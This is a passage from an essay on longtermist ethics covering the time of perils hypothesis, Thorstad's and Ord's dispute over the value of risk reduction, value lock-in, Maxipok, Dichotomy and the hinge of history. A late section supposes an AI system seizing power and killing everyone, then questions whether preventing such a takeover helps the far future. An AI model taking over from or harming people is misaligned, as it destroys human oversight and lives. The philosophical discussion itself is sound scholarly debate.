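Pessimists about existential risk can still hold that the stakes are enormous if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. On this view, risk is high because new technology has given people the means to destroy themselves and they have not yet learned to control it.

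Let the dangerous period last N centuries, counting this one, and let q be the risk per century afterwards. A safe future is then worth v(1 − q)/q. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains a small amount within the dangerous period, never more than fv, plus

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The table shows the total gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

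| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The danger must therefore end soon and almost completely. If the extinction risk is 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries, so safety after that adds almost nothing to the expected value of the future.

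Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to manage its own power. *High risk, low reward* replies that nobody has explained how wisdom could reduce risk so much, so quickly. Greater unity between nations, for example, would give governments more reason to protect everyone. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if their governments acted for the whole world, the number of people they care about would grow less than sevenfold. That increase would be valuable, but much smaller than the hypothesis needs.

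The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more detailed argument. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that in the model danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as engineered diseases and AI. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, although each country would rather let others pay.

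Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural dangers make up only a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the next century. A hostile AI system or a group able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they would come too late to make the dangerous period short.

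Tarsney adds that most of the risks people worry about today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so later inventions may bring worse ones. These objections show that the hypothesis lacks good support, but not that it is false. Thorstad also does not examine one argument for it, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk.

### Disputed assumptions

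In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad examines well-known estimates of the value of safety, including Bostrom's calculation that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by one part in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over all future time as a single quantity that people today can reduce. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

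Ord replied in the online discussion of *Three mistakes* that nobody has to bring about that fall in risk themselves, and that there only has to be some chance it will happen. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risks that low do occur in nature. This answers the objection that Bostrom asks the impossible of present people, but the calculation still has to include that chance. If it were one in a million, Ord's example of a small chance, the same cut in this century's risk would be worth about 100 lives instead of 100 million. Ord thinks the true chance is much higher.

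Thorstad also objects that estimates for one danger leave out all the others. He reworks the estimate for the $250 billion health programme that Greaves and MacAskill use in their pandemic example. The original study assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and one of its methods put the cost of saving a year of life at $18 to $50. Thorstad counts only the reduction in this century's risk and adds a constant total risk of 20% per century, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. With a total risk of 1%, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000, still far above the roughly $100 per year of life that the best global health charities achieve.

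He also argues that estimates based on how many people a region could support don't account for how populations behave. One projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman. Even enthusiastic settlers might spend 1,000 years filling each new planet before moving 5 light years to the next. That would reduce the settlement speed Tarsney assumes twentyfold and lower his threshold from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 per year.

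Ord considers these to be different assumptions, not mistakes. He thinks it is more contentious to assume that risk will stay high than to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. He notes that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would bring the expected duration above a million years. He had already argued in *The Precipice* that high risk in every century makes reducing this century's risk less valuable. He thinks the better criticism is that the estimates may be correct as expected values but come mostly from unlikely, extremely long futures.

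Uncertainty about later risk does weaken Thorstad's result considerably. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and there is a 10% chance that the risk then falls to one in a million per century and a 90% chance that it stays where it is. Surviving this century is worth

0.1 × 1,000,000v + 0.9 × 5v ≈ 100,000v,

and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 2,000v, compared with 0.1v if the risk were certain to stay high. If the chance of safety were only 1 in 10,000, the same cut would be worth about 2v. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely lasting safety is, and a modest probability is enough to restore the enormous stakes.

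Thorstad and Ord agree that safety would be hard to maintain. A generation that runs a one in ten risk takes on as much risk as 100,000 generations would at one in a million each. Every generation would have to make sacrifices for people it will never meet, and it could not punish later generations that refused to do the same. Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed total of risk, though the constitution would itself have to be locked in.

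### What lock-in would have to change

Tarsney's model can also apply to values, with the state to be preserved being a world governed by good values. Here r is the yearly rate at which events erase the difference between those values and the ones that would otherwise have prevailed. Tarsney expects this rate to be higher than for extinction, because people can undo a reform, or adopt it later if the first attempt fails. A reform that lasts 200 years on average has an r of 1 in 200, which is about 37 times too high for the model to favor long-term work, even if humanity settles space.

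On his cautious figures, lock-in would have to cut the rate below 1 in 7,400 per year if civilisation spreads to the stars, and below 1 in 83 million if it stays on Earth. These thresholds apply if getting the values right matters as much as whether civilisation exists. If it matters only a tenth as much, the first threshold falls to about 1 in 13,000. If civilisation stays on Earth, no rate would then be low enough, because 500 million years would be too short for the gain to add up to one unit.

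An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years has a failure rate of 1 in 1.4 million per year. That rate easily meets the threshold for a civilisation that settles the stars. If civilisation stays on Earth, the rate would be low enough only if $1 million could shift the odds about 60 times as much as Tarsney assumes.

Lock-in creates enormous stakes only where bad values would also have lasted. If a tyranny would collapse after about 300 years and give way to the same good values anyway, even a constitution that never failed would make a difference that faded at about 1 in 300 per year.

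Extinction also ends the difference, so r can't be lower than the yearly risk of extinction. A constant 20% risk per century is about 1 in 450 per year, too high for any set of values to matter for long. Lock-in would therefore have to end the time of perils as well as keep values fixed. A world government with loyal AI enforcers might do both by preventing wars and banning dangerous weapons, though a tyranny could do this as effectively as a good government.

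In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says several mechanisms that could produce such lasting effects are fairly likely to arrive within our lifetimes, though he is not very confident that lock-in will occur. But if civilisation spreads to the stars, even a 1% chance of reducing r to one in a million would make the expected gain about 470,000 times that of the vitamin supplements. This holds only if $1 million can shift the odds between good and bad values as much as Tarsney assumes it can shift the odds of survival, and if the people spending it know which values are better.

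## Extinction and lock-in compared

If lock-in lasted as long as civilisation, it could matter as much as extinction, or more. People who think it matters more may mean any of three things, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

They may mean that most of the future's expected value lies in locked-in futures. This is plausible, because a civilisation has to be very stable to last for billions of years, but it is no reason to work on lock-in. If every surviving civilisation would lock in the same good values, all the value would lie in locked-in futures, but survival would be the only thing left to influence.

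They may mean instead that most of the variation in value comes from which lock-in occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and otherwise even odds of a locked-in future worth 100 and one worth 10. A surviving future is then worth 55 on average. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely outcomes differ, and here it has two parts:

- from survival, 0.9 × 0.1 × 55² ≈ 272
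- from which lock-in occurs, 0.9 × 45² ≈ 1,823

Survival explains about 13% of the total. If the two locked-in futures were worth 100 and 90, survival would explain about 97%. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the gap in value between the locked-in futures.

Finally, they may mean that the best things people can do today work by influencing lock-in. Ord argues for this in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, saying that if humanity's values might get locked in at some stage, improving them beforehand could give people better values for millions of years. Shares of variance don't settle whether influencing lock-in is best. In the example with futures worth 100 and 10, lock-in explains nearly seven times as much variance as survival. But moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival gains 0.55, while moving one point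 from the bad lock-in to the good one gains 0.9. Someone who can shift the odds of extinction twice as easily would therefore do more good by working on extinction.

### Maxipok

Bostrom gave people who want to help the long-term future a simple rule of thumb, Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that this rule leaves out too much. Their formula, as described earlier, splits the gain from an action x over a baseline b into two parts. With P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, the gain is

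(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the rest is its trajectory impact. Under maxipok, only the existential impact counts. Beckstead originally counted preventing a catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change, but here, as in *Past and future trajectory changes*, the term covers only improvements made in other ways.

The two impacts can point in opposite directions. In a case called Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have gained the ability to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If a surviving future without the government is worth 100, forming it changes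 expected value by

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

Maxipok recommends the government even though it makes the future worse in expectation. Any permanent loss above 1% would have been enough.

The result depends on the loss being permanent and the danger being brief. If authoritarian control faded after a few centuries, the government would be the better choice. It would also be better if terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in each of the next six centuries. Without the government, humanity would then have only a 0.99⁶ ≈ 94% chance of reaching a future worth 100, which is slightly worse than a guaranteed future worth 95.

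One critic replied in an online discussion that a rule of thumb can't be true or false. Bostrom himself described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, so on this view it should be judged by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules. Showing that better actions sometimes exist would not be enough to discard it, because people also need a practical way to find them. Another reader argued that Maxipok is easier to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should become permanent.

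These are good reasons not to reject Maxipok because of one imagined case. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the stronger principle that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. But even as a rule of thumb, Maxipok will often mislead people if the future can easily turn out much better or worse without a catastrophe.

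### Whether futures fall into two groups

Dichotomy is the claim that almost all possible futures are either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a precise version, which adds that nothing people do can move the future outside those two groups. If differences within each group are also small, the only way to do much good is to make a future in the valuable group more likely, as Maxipok recommends.

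Bostrom suggested something similar in a 2013 reply to Beckstead. He thought the idea of existential risk was most useful if likely futures were either very good or very bad, rather than varying continuously. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, he wrote, and many sufficiently good civilisations might eventually approach the best possible path. He also counted getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state as an existential catastrophe. But he allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term future might vary with them.

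The three main arguments for Dichotomy are that survivors might converge on good values, that value might have a low ceiling, and that the best uses of resources might be far better than all others. A low ceiling would make most decent futures close to the best possible, but it has the problems with large populations and terrible futures discussed earlier.

### Whether survivors would converge on good values

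Any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be drawn towards achieving 90% of it, much as a planet's gravity either captures a passing object or lets it escape. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could rule the world and create almost any kind of society. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

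One reason for optimism is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose a person gets ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x on themselves, and 0.001y from spending y on doing good. They will spend their first 1,000 units of wealth on themselves and everything else on doing good, so someone with a billion units will give away all but a millionth of their wealth. Since future people could be extremely rich, they might devote most of the universe's resources to doing good even if they care about it only weakly.

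But other desires can be just as hard to satisfy. People might want to live as long as possible, collect galaxies, own more than their rivals or build endless temples to their god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, also cites billionaires' giving as evidence. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, yet they give away only about $50 billion a year. This is weak evidence, since owning a few billion dollars is very different from owning a galaxy.

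Convergence would produce a near-best future only if most powerful people reached accurate moral views and were motivated to act on them. Today's broad agreement about health, wealth and freedom may not last, because those things are useful for almost any goal. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences can both support curing malaria. With enough technology, the first might want to fill the universe with undifferentiated bliss, which the second might find almost worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after 10 metres each but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

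Past moral progress is also less reassuring than it seems. We judge history by modern values, so whatever process produced those values will look like progress to us. Victims of slavery and discrimination helped end these wrongs by protesting and organising, but chickens can't do that, and people might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude.

Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and reasoning, which might remove much moral disagreement. But people choose their advisers and decide what to ask them. Politicians, for example, usually want advice on how to carry out their programme, not on whether their basic values are wrong.

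Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, the truth might seem so alien that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there aren't, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

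That degree of precision matters only if small disagreements would greatly reduce the value of the future. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that they would, because that value may be the product of many factors. If so, a civilisation could do well on most of them and still lose nearly all the value by failing badly on one. Someone who thinks many different societies would be close to the best possible might consider rough agreement enough.

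Trade could make wide agreement less important. Suppose most people want a pleasant human civilisation, while a small minority wants as much wellbeing as possible throughout the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. Trade helps less when both groups want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over resources.

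MacAskill estimates that a surviving future will achieve, on average, 5% to 10% of the value it could have. He had earlier put the figure below 1%. An average of 7% could reflect a 7% chance of a near-perfect future and a 93% chance of a nearly worthless one, or near-certainty of a future 7% as good as the best. The first case fits Dichotomy. In that case, nearly everything at stake depends on avoiding existential catastrophe, though most of the catastrophes might be bad lock-ins rather than extinctions.

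### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Even without convergence, futures might fall into two groups if one use of matter and energy is vastly better than all the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made anything else would be almost worthless compared with one that made valorium.

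For this argument to work, the best use must beat the uses people are likely to choose, not just those that are physically possible. Almost every way to arrange a tonne of metal fails to make a car, but that doesn't mean General Motors is likely to fail to make one. MacAskill and Assadi therefore ask whether the best use is more than a thousand times better than the average of the other likely uses that have positive value.

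Some people's experiences suggest that the best moments of life could be far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Both could be true if pleasures of one kind level off while some kinds are much greater than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either may be far better than eating ice cream.

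People can also ask themselves whether they would prefer ten years that are always as good as the best moments of their lives, or three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is about one part in 1,200 of ten years, so someone who prefers the first option probably doesn't believe the best possible experience is thousands of times better than the best they have had. Neither option involves risk, so caution about gambling can't explain the preference.

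The view that the worst suffering outweighs the greatest happiness may still reflect a lack of imagination. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, but nothing can improve them as much so quickly. Natural selection would therefore have favored terrible pain more than overwhelming joy, and other minds might be capable of much greater happiness than ours. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open, and the evidence is too thin to settle it.

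### Divided resources and uncertainty

Dichotomy can fail even if valorium exists. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might make valorium. The future could then have anything from almost none to almost all of its possible value, depending on how much space each group controls. Slightly increasing the share held by people with better values would make the future slightly better without preventing any existential catastrophe.

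A reader objected that if space is divided among a vast number of groups, their differences might average out, making all surviving futures about equally good. For example, if each of ten equal and independent groups has a 10% chance of using its territory well, the total share used well will typically differ from 10% by about nine percentage points. With a million groups, the typical difference is only 0.03 points.

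However, this works only if the groups' values vary independently. Groups that all came from Earth would share much of their history, and might also share AI systems or a constitution. Having many groups reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't remove the effect of what they share. If an early decision raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the future would be a tenth better however many groups there were.

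*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose you give equal credence to a theory on which every surviving future is worth about 100 and a theory on which surviving futures are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Your overall forecast will then include many intermediate futures, so it won't fall into two groups.

An exception arises if the theory that supports Dichotomy also implies that the best futures are far more valuable, because it could then dominate the average despite being less likely. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to more extreme theories. Someone who takes seriously the idea that the best use of resources is 1,000 times better than the usual uses should also consider that it might be 100,000 or 10 billion times better. Unless their credence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme theories will dominate, and the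 expected value may not be finite. This is a reason to distrust the exception, although philosophers disagree about how to compare value across moral theories.

### A weaker Dichotomy

Some critics think that *Beyond Existential Risk* refutes a claim few people held. One of them, who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb, proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value otherwise available. Lock-ins that bad would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. This critic accepts exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a worthless one.

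This weaker claim matters a great deal in the earlier example, where outcomes are worth 0, 10 and 100. The difference between extinction and survival explains only 13% of the variance. But if the future worth 10 also counts as an existential catastrophe, whether a catastrophe occurs explains more than 99%. Maxipok could therefore remain a good guide even if lock-in accounts for most of what is at stake.

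It is hard to say how many lock-ins are that bad. If value is a product of factors, and each serious mistake halves it, one permanent mistake would leave 50% of the possible value and four would leave about 6%. The weaker Dichotomy is more plausible for the lasting rule of a cruel dictator than for a constitution with a few bad clauses. MacAskill and Assadi want people to take the smaller losses seriously too. They propose working on any "grand challenge", meaning an event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

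### How much room there is to improve

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares survival with flourishing, the value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction and permanent disempowerment. Suppose the chance of survival this century is 80%, and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Ensuring survival would gain 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best would gain 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. With a 99% chance of survival and a surviving future 1% as good as the best, the ratio would be 9,801.

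These figures measure what people would gain by solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Suppose the value of a surviving future is the product of ten factors, each at 80% of its best level. The future is then about 11% as good as it could be, and perfecting all ten factors would make it nine times better. Perfecting only one would make it 25% better. If the chance of survival is also 80%, ensuring survival would raise expected value by the same 25%.

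*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, overlooks this when it extends the argument to hundreds of factors. It suggests that an average future might then have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than survival, even if improvement were extremely hard. With 200 factors at 80% each, a surviving future would indeed have only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the best possible value. But perfecting one factor would increase that value by just 25%. The astronomical gain would require fixing nearly all the factors together.

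This favours work that could improve many factors at once. MacAskill hopes for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could reach a near-best future without knowing in advance what it looks like. Existential risk would be very low, different moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many options remained open. More specific proposals include having major treaties expire unless governments renew them, temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI.

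MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to prioritising such improvements is that they are hard to make. He considers work on flourishing roughly as important as work on survival, but isn't confident that it is more important. He adds another reason to favour work on flourishing, which comes from the economist Philip Trammell. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably less well coordinated than most, so the futures people save may be worse than average.

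### What doubt about lasting effects implies for AI takeover

Someone could reject Dichotomy and still focus on extinction, on the grounds that the effects of everything else eventually fade. But this argument also undermines a common reason for worrying about AI. An AI system that seized power and killed everyone would probably go on to build a large civilisation of its own. If we can't predict how today's events will affect the quality of a distant civilisation, we can't predict that this one would be worse than ours. Preventing the takeover would still save everyone alive, but would have no predictable benefit for the far future.

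MacAskill and Assadi conclude that a consistent sceptic should replace Maxipok with the narrower rule of maximising the probability that some civilisation originating from humanity survives. That rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranked as the highest priority among existential risks. A participant in the EA Forum's *Discussion thread existential choices debate week* in March 2025 drew the same distinction. They counted AI descended from human civilisation as part of "we", and thought existential risk from AI was almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive. They thought the risk of all such intelligence going extinct came mainly from future wars.

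Most people who worry about AI takeover expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. In his Forethought essay on lasting effects, MacAskill asks why they feel able to judge this but not whether a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. They could reply that human societies resemble one another much more than any of them resembles an AI civilisation. That is a fair reason to be more confident about takeover, but people who give it accept that an event short of extinction can have predictable effects on the far future. The remaining question is which other events can too.

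Even the case for preventing extinction requires some judgement of this kind. Another species or aliens might replace humanity, so preventing extinction helps the far future only if the replacements wouldn't be much better than humans.

### How much this century might settle

*Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

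The example with futures worth 100 and 10 illustrates such an estimate. The total variance is about 2,095, and a third of that is 698. If this century settles whether humanity survives, the variance falls by 272. It would fall by the other 426 if there were also a 23% chance that, given survival, this century settled which lock-in occurs. Lock-in would then account for about 61% of the fall. MacAskill does not use these numbers, but they show that his estimate doesn't require lock-in to be likely this century.

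He bases the estimate on a series of judgements and gives no calculation for it. When he wrote in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will cause explosive technological and industrial growth. Such growth could turn a small lead into overwhelming power for one country or alliance, and give its leaders the means and a reason to secure their position. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would gain more from staying in power. If settlers could easily defend star systems, the first division of space might also last without anyone intending it to.

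Several of these judgements depend on one another, so slower progress in AI would lower many of the probabilities together. The one-third figure is best read as an informed guess. It also measures how much events will settle, not how much anyone can influence them. If a war between two evenly matched powers decided which values prevailed for ever, it could remove much of the variance while leaving most people no way to affect the result.

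## Whether this century is unusually decisive

If civilisation can enter a permanent state but can never leave one, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of this every year. The chance that it happens within 10,000 years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

If the chance of value lock-in stays at 0.1% a year, lock-in is almost certain to happen eventually, but the chance that it happens within the next century is about 9.5%. Someone who accepts these figures can therefore expect it to come long after everyone now alive has died. The near-certainty also depends on the danger persisting. If the yearly chance started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value each year, the chance of lock-in ever happening would be about 9.5%.

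### The hinge of history

In 2011 Parfit wrote that we already live in the decisive time, which he called "the hinge of history", and that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. He offered little argument for this.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tests a more precise claim. He defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. The hinge of history claim is that, out of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, we are among the most influential, perhaps in the top million. A time can be pivotal without being influential in this sense. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the course of history but had no way of knowing it could not have turned resources into much expected good.

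MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether altruists should spend their money now or save it for later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than that, the money's share of the economy also grows sevenfold. Waiting 200 years loses very little if civilisation will last for billions of years.

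Later people may also know better what to do with the money. Suppose the right project is worth 1 unit, and we have a 60% chance of picking it while our successors have an 80% chance. Passing the money on then raises the expected value by 0.2 units, before any interest. Only unusually good opportunities today could outweigh these advantages.

The argument about stakes doesn't require the present to be the most influential time. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance that we are might make work on extinction or lock-in better in expectation than ordinary charity. Someone who was sure that the most influential time lay in the future could save for it. Whether that time is now therefore mostly affects what people who accept the argument should do, unless savings can't last until then.

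### The case against

MacAskill's first objection is that the claim starts out extremely improbable. Before considering any evidence, he thinks, we should reason as if someone had picked us at random from everyone who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸,

which is about the chance of drawing a royal flush three times in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, it is one in 100 million.

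A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires a factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for imminent lock-in, or for a time of perils, consists of informal arguments about future events. MacAskill doubts that such arguments could provide evidence millions of times stronger than a good trial does.

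People also tend to overrate the importance of their own times. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states, arguing that this was the one moment in 10,000 ages. The first Christians and the people who lived through the world wars might have felt much the same. In 2019, MacAskill supposed that about one century in a hundred would look like the hinge to those living in it even if it wasn't. Seeming to live at the hinge can then raise the probability at most 100-fold, from a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. After weighing other evidence, he put the chance that this is the most influential time at 0.1% to 1%, though he called these figures made-up and unstable.

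MacAskill's second objection is that people have become better able to shape the distant future as their knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. They knew nothing about how long humanity might last, and would have done more good by passing money on to us than by trying to shape the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had heard of nuclear winter. Since knowledge keeps growing, he expects later people to be more influential than we are.

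In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that people in 1600 were probably bad at investing for the distant future too. If the value of spending and the value of investing have risen together, the trend is no reason to prefer investing now. Mogensen also finds the distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. This makes the objection hard to apply to value lock-in, because someone who wants better values to become permanent may need to spend and invest at the same time.

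### Evidence from being early

We all live on one planet, and if vastly more people are to come, we are among the very first. We might expect people in that position to have unusual influence, because each of them is a larger share of civilisation than anyone will be later, they can communicate almost instantly, and a single disaster could kill them all.

Suppose that 10²⁴ people will live, and that the million most influential are all among the first trillion. Someone who knows they are among the first trillion then has a one in a million chance of being in that group, up from one in a million trillion. If influence is concentrated that early, the uncontroversial fact that we are among the first trillion people makes us a trillion times more likely to be among the most influential.

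The top-million standard also makes the claim sound needlessly unlikely. If the million most influential people were all alive today, a person picked at random from the world's 8 billion would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. This century could therefore matter more than any other even if each person alive has a low chance of being in the top million.

MacAskill accepts that being early is important evidence, but thinks it is easy to exaggerate. Humanity might stay within the Solar System, where messages take only hours, for tens of thousands of years, so the period in which one group can influence everyone could be long.

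He thinks the best argument that we live at the most influential time is that economic growth is unusually fast. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow down. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of rapid growth should therefore see at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. But this doesn't favour our century over one 500 years from now, which is the comparison that matters for deciding whether to save resources for later.

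### Which prior to use

In the online discussion of *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord objects to spreading the probability evenly over time, because extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once. If the event has a constant 0.1% chance each year until it happens, the chance that it happens in the first century is 9.5%, but the chance that it happens in the tenth is only 3.9%, because it will probably have happened already.

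Nobody knows the true yearly chance, so Ord uses a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for events of unknown frequency. If something has not happened in n periods, its chance of happening in the next one is 1/(n + 2). Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers to measure history in lives instead of years. By his estimate, about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 1 in 20. He also prefers a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

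| Prior | Starting probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 10²⁴ people | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ |
| Even spread over 10¹⁴ people | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| Laplace's rule, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 220 |
| Laplace's rule, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 2 |

The uniform priors give the probability that a person is among the million most influential people, while Laplace's rule gives the probability that a pivotal event happens this century. MacAskill cares about the first because nobody today might be able to influence a pivotal event, even if one happens.

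He also thinks Laplace's rule gives strange results. Its answer depends on whether the counting starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. The rule also implies that humanity had only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event. And the first person would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions would follow.

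Ord agrees that the rule is wrong for strength, and applies it mainly to events that rule out later events of the same kind. He objects that spreading probability evenly across centuries would make extinction or permanent lock-in next century almost impossible, whatever the evidence.

Uncertainty about the prior favours Ord. Someone who is 90% confident in a prior of 1 in 100 million and 10% confident in a prior of 1 in 20 should start from about 0.5%. A Bayes factor of 22 would then be enough to reach 10%, though the evidence would still have to be good enough to provide it. MacAskill's claim that no realistic evidence could suffice therefore holds only if one is very confident in his prior.

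Mogensen finds a different fault. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive and spread to the stars, whereas Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, there would be no urgency about preventing extinction. Dropping the assumption also changes the arithmetic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is then at least

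0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1 in 77,000,

which is more than 10 trillion times MacAskill's figure of 10⁻¹⁸.

This reply helps the case for preventing extinction more than the case for influencing lock-in. Nearly all the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. In futures where some set of values lasts for billions of years, an even spread still makes it very unlikely that we are the people best placed to choose them.

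### A penalty on extraordinary influence

Hanson has suggested a more general rule against hypotheses that give one person enormous influence. If a hypothesis implies that one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position, so Hanson would divide the probability of being that person by N. This penalty grows as fast as the stakes, so a larger N doesn't make the hypothesis more worth acting on. If 8 billion people today decide the fate of 10²⁴, there are about 100 trillion future people for each of them, and the probability is divided by about 100 trillion.

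Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, examined this rule in his 2013 essay "Pascal's Muggle". In a variation on the Pascal's mugging puzzle, a stranger claims to be able to save an unimaginably large number of lives, then performs an apparent miracle to support the claim. Anyone who applied the penalty strictly would have to keep disbelieving the stranger whatever happened next, because a hallucination would always be more likely. Yudkowsky found it hard to accept that no possible evidence could convince a rational person of the stranger's claim.

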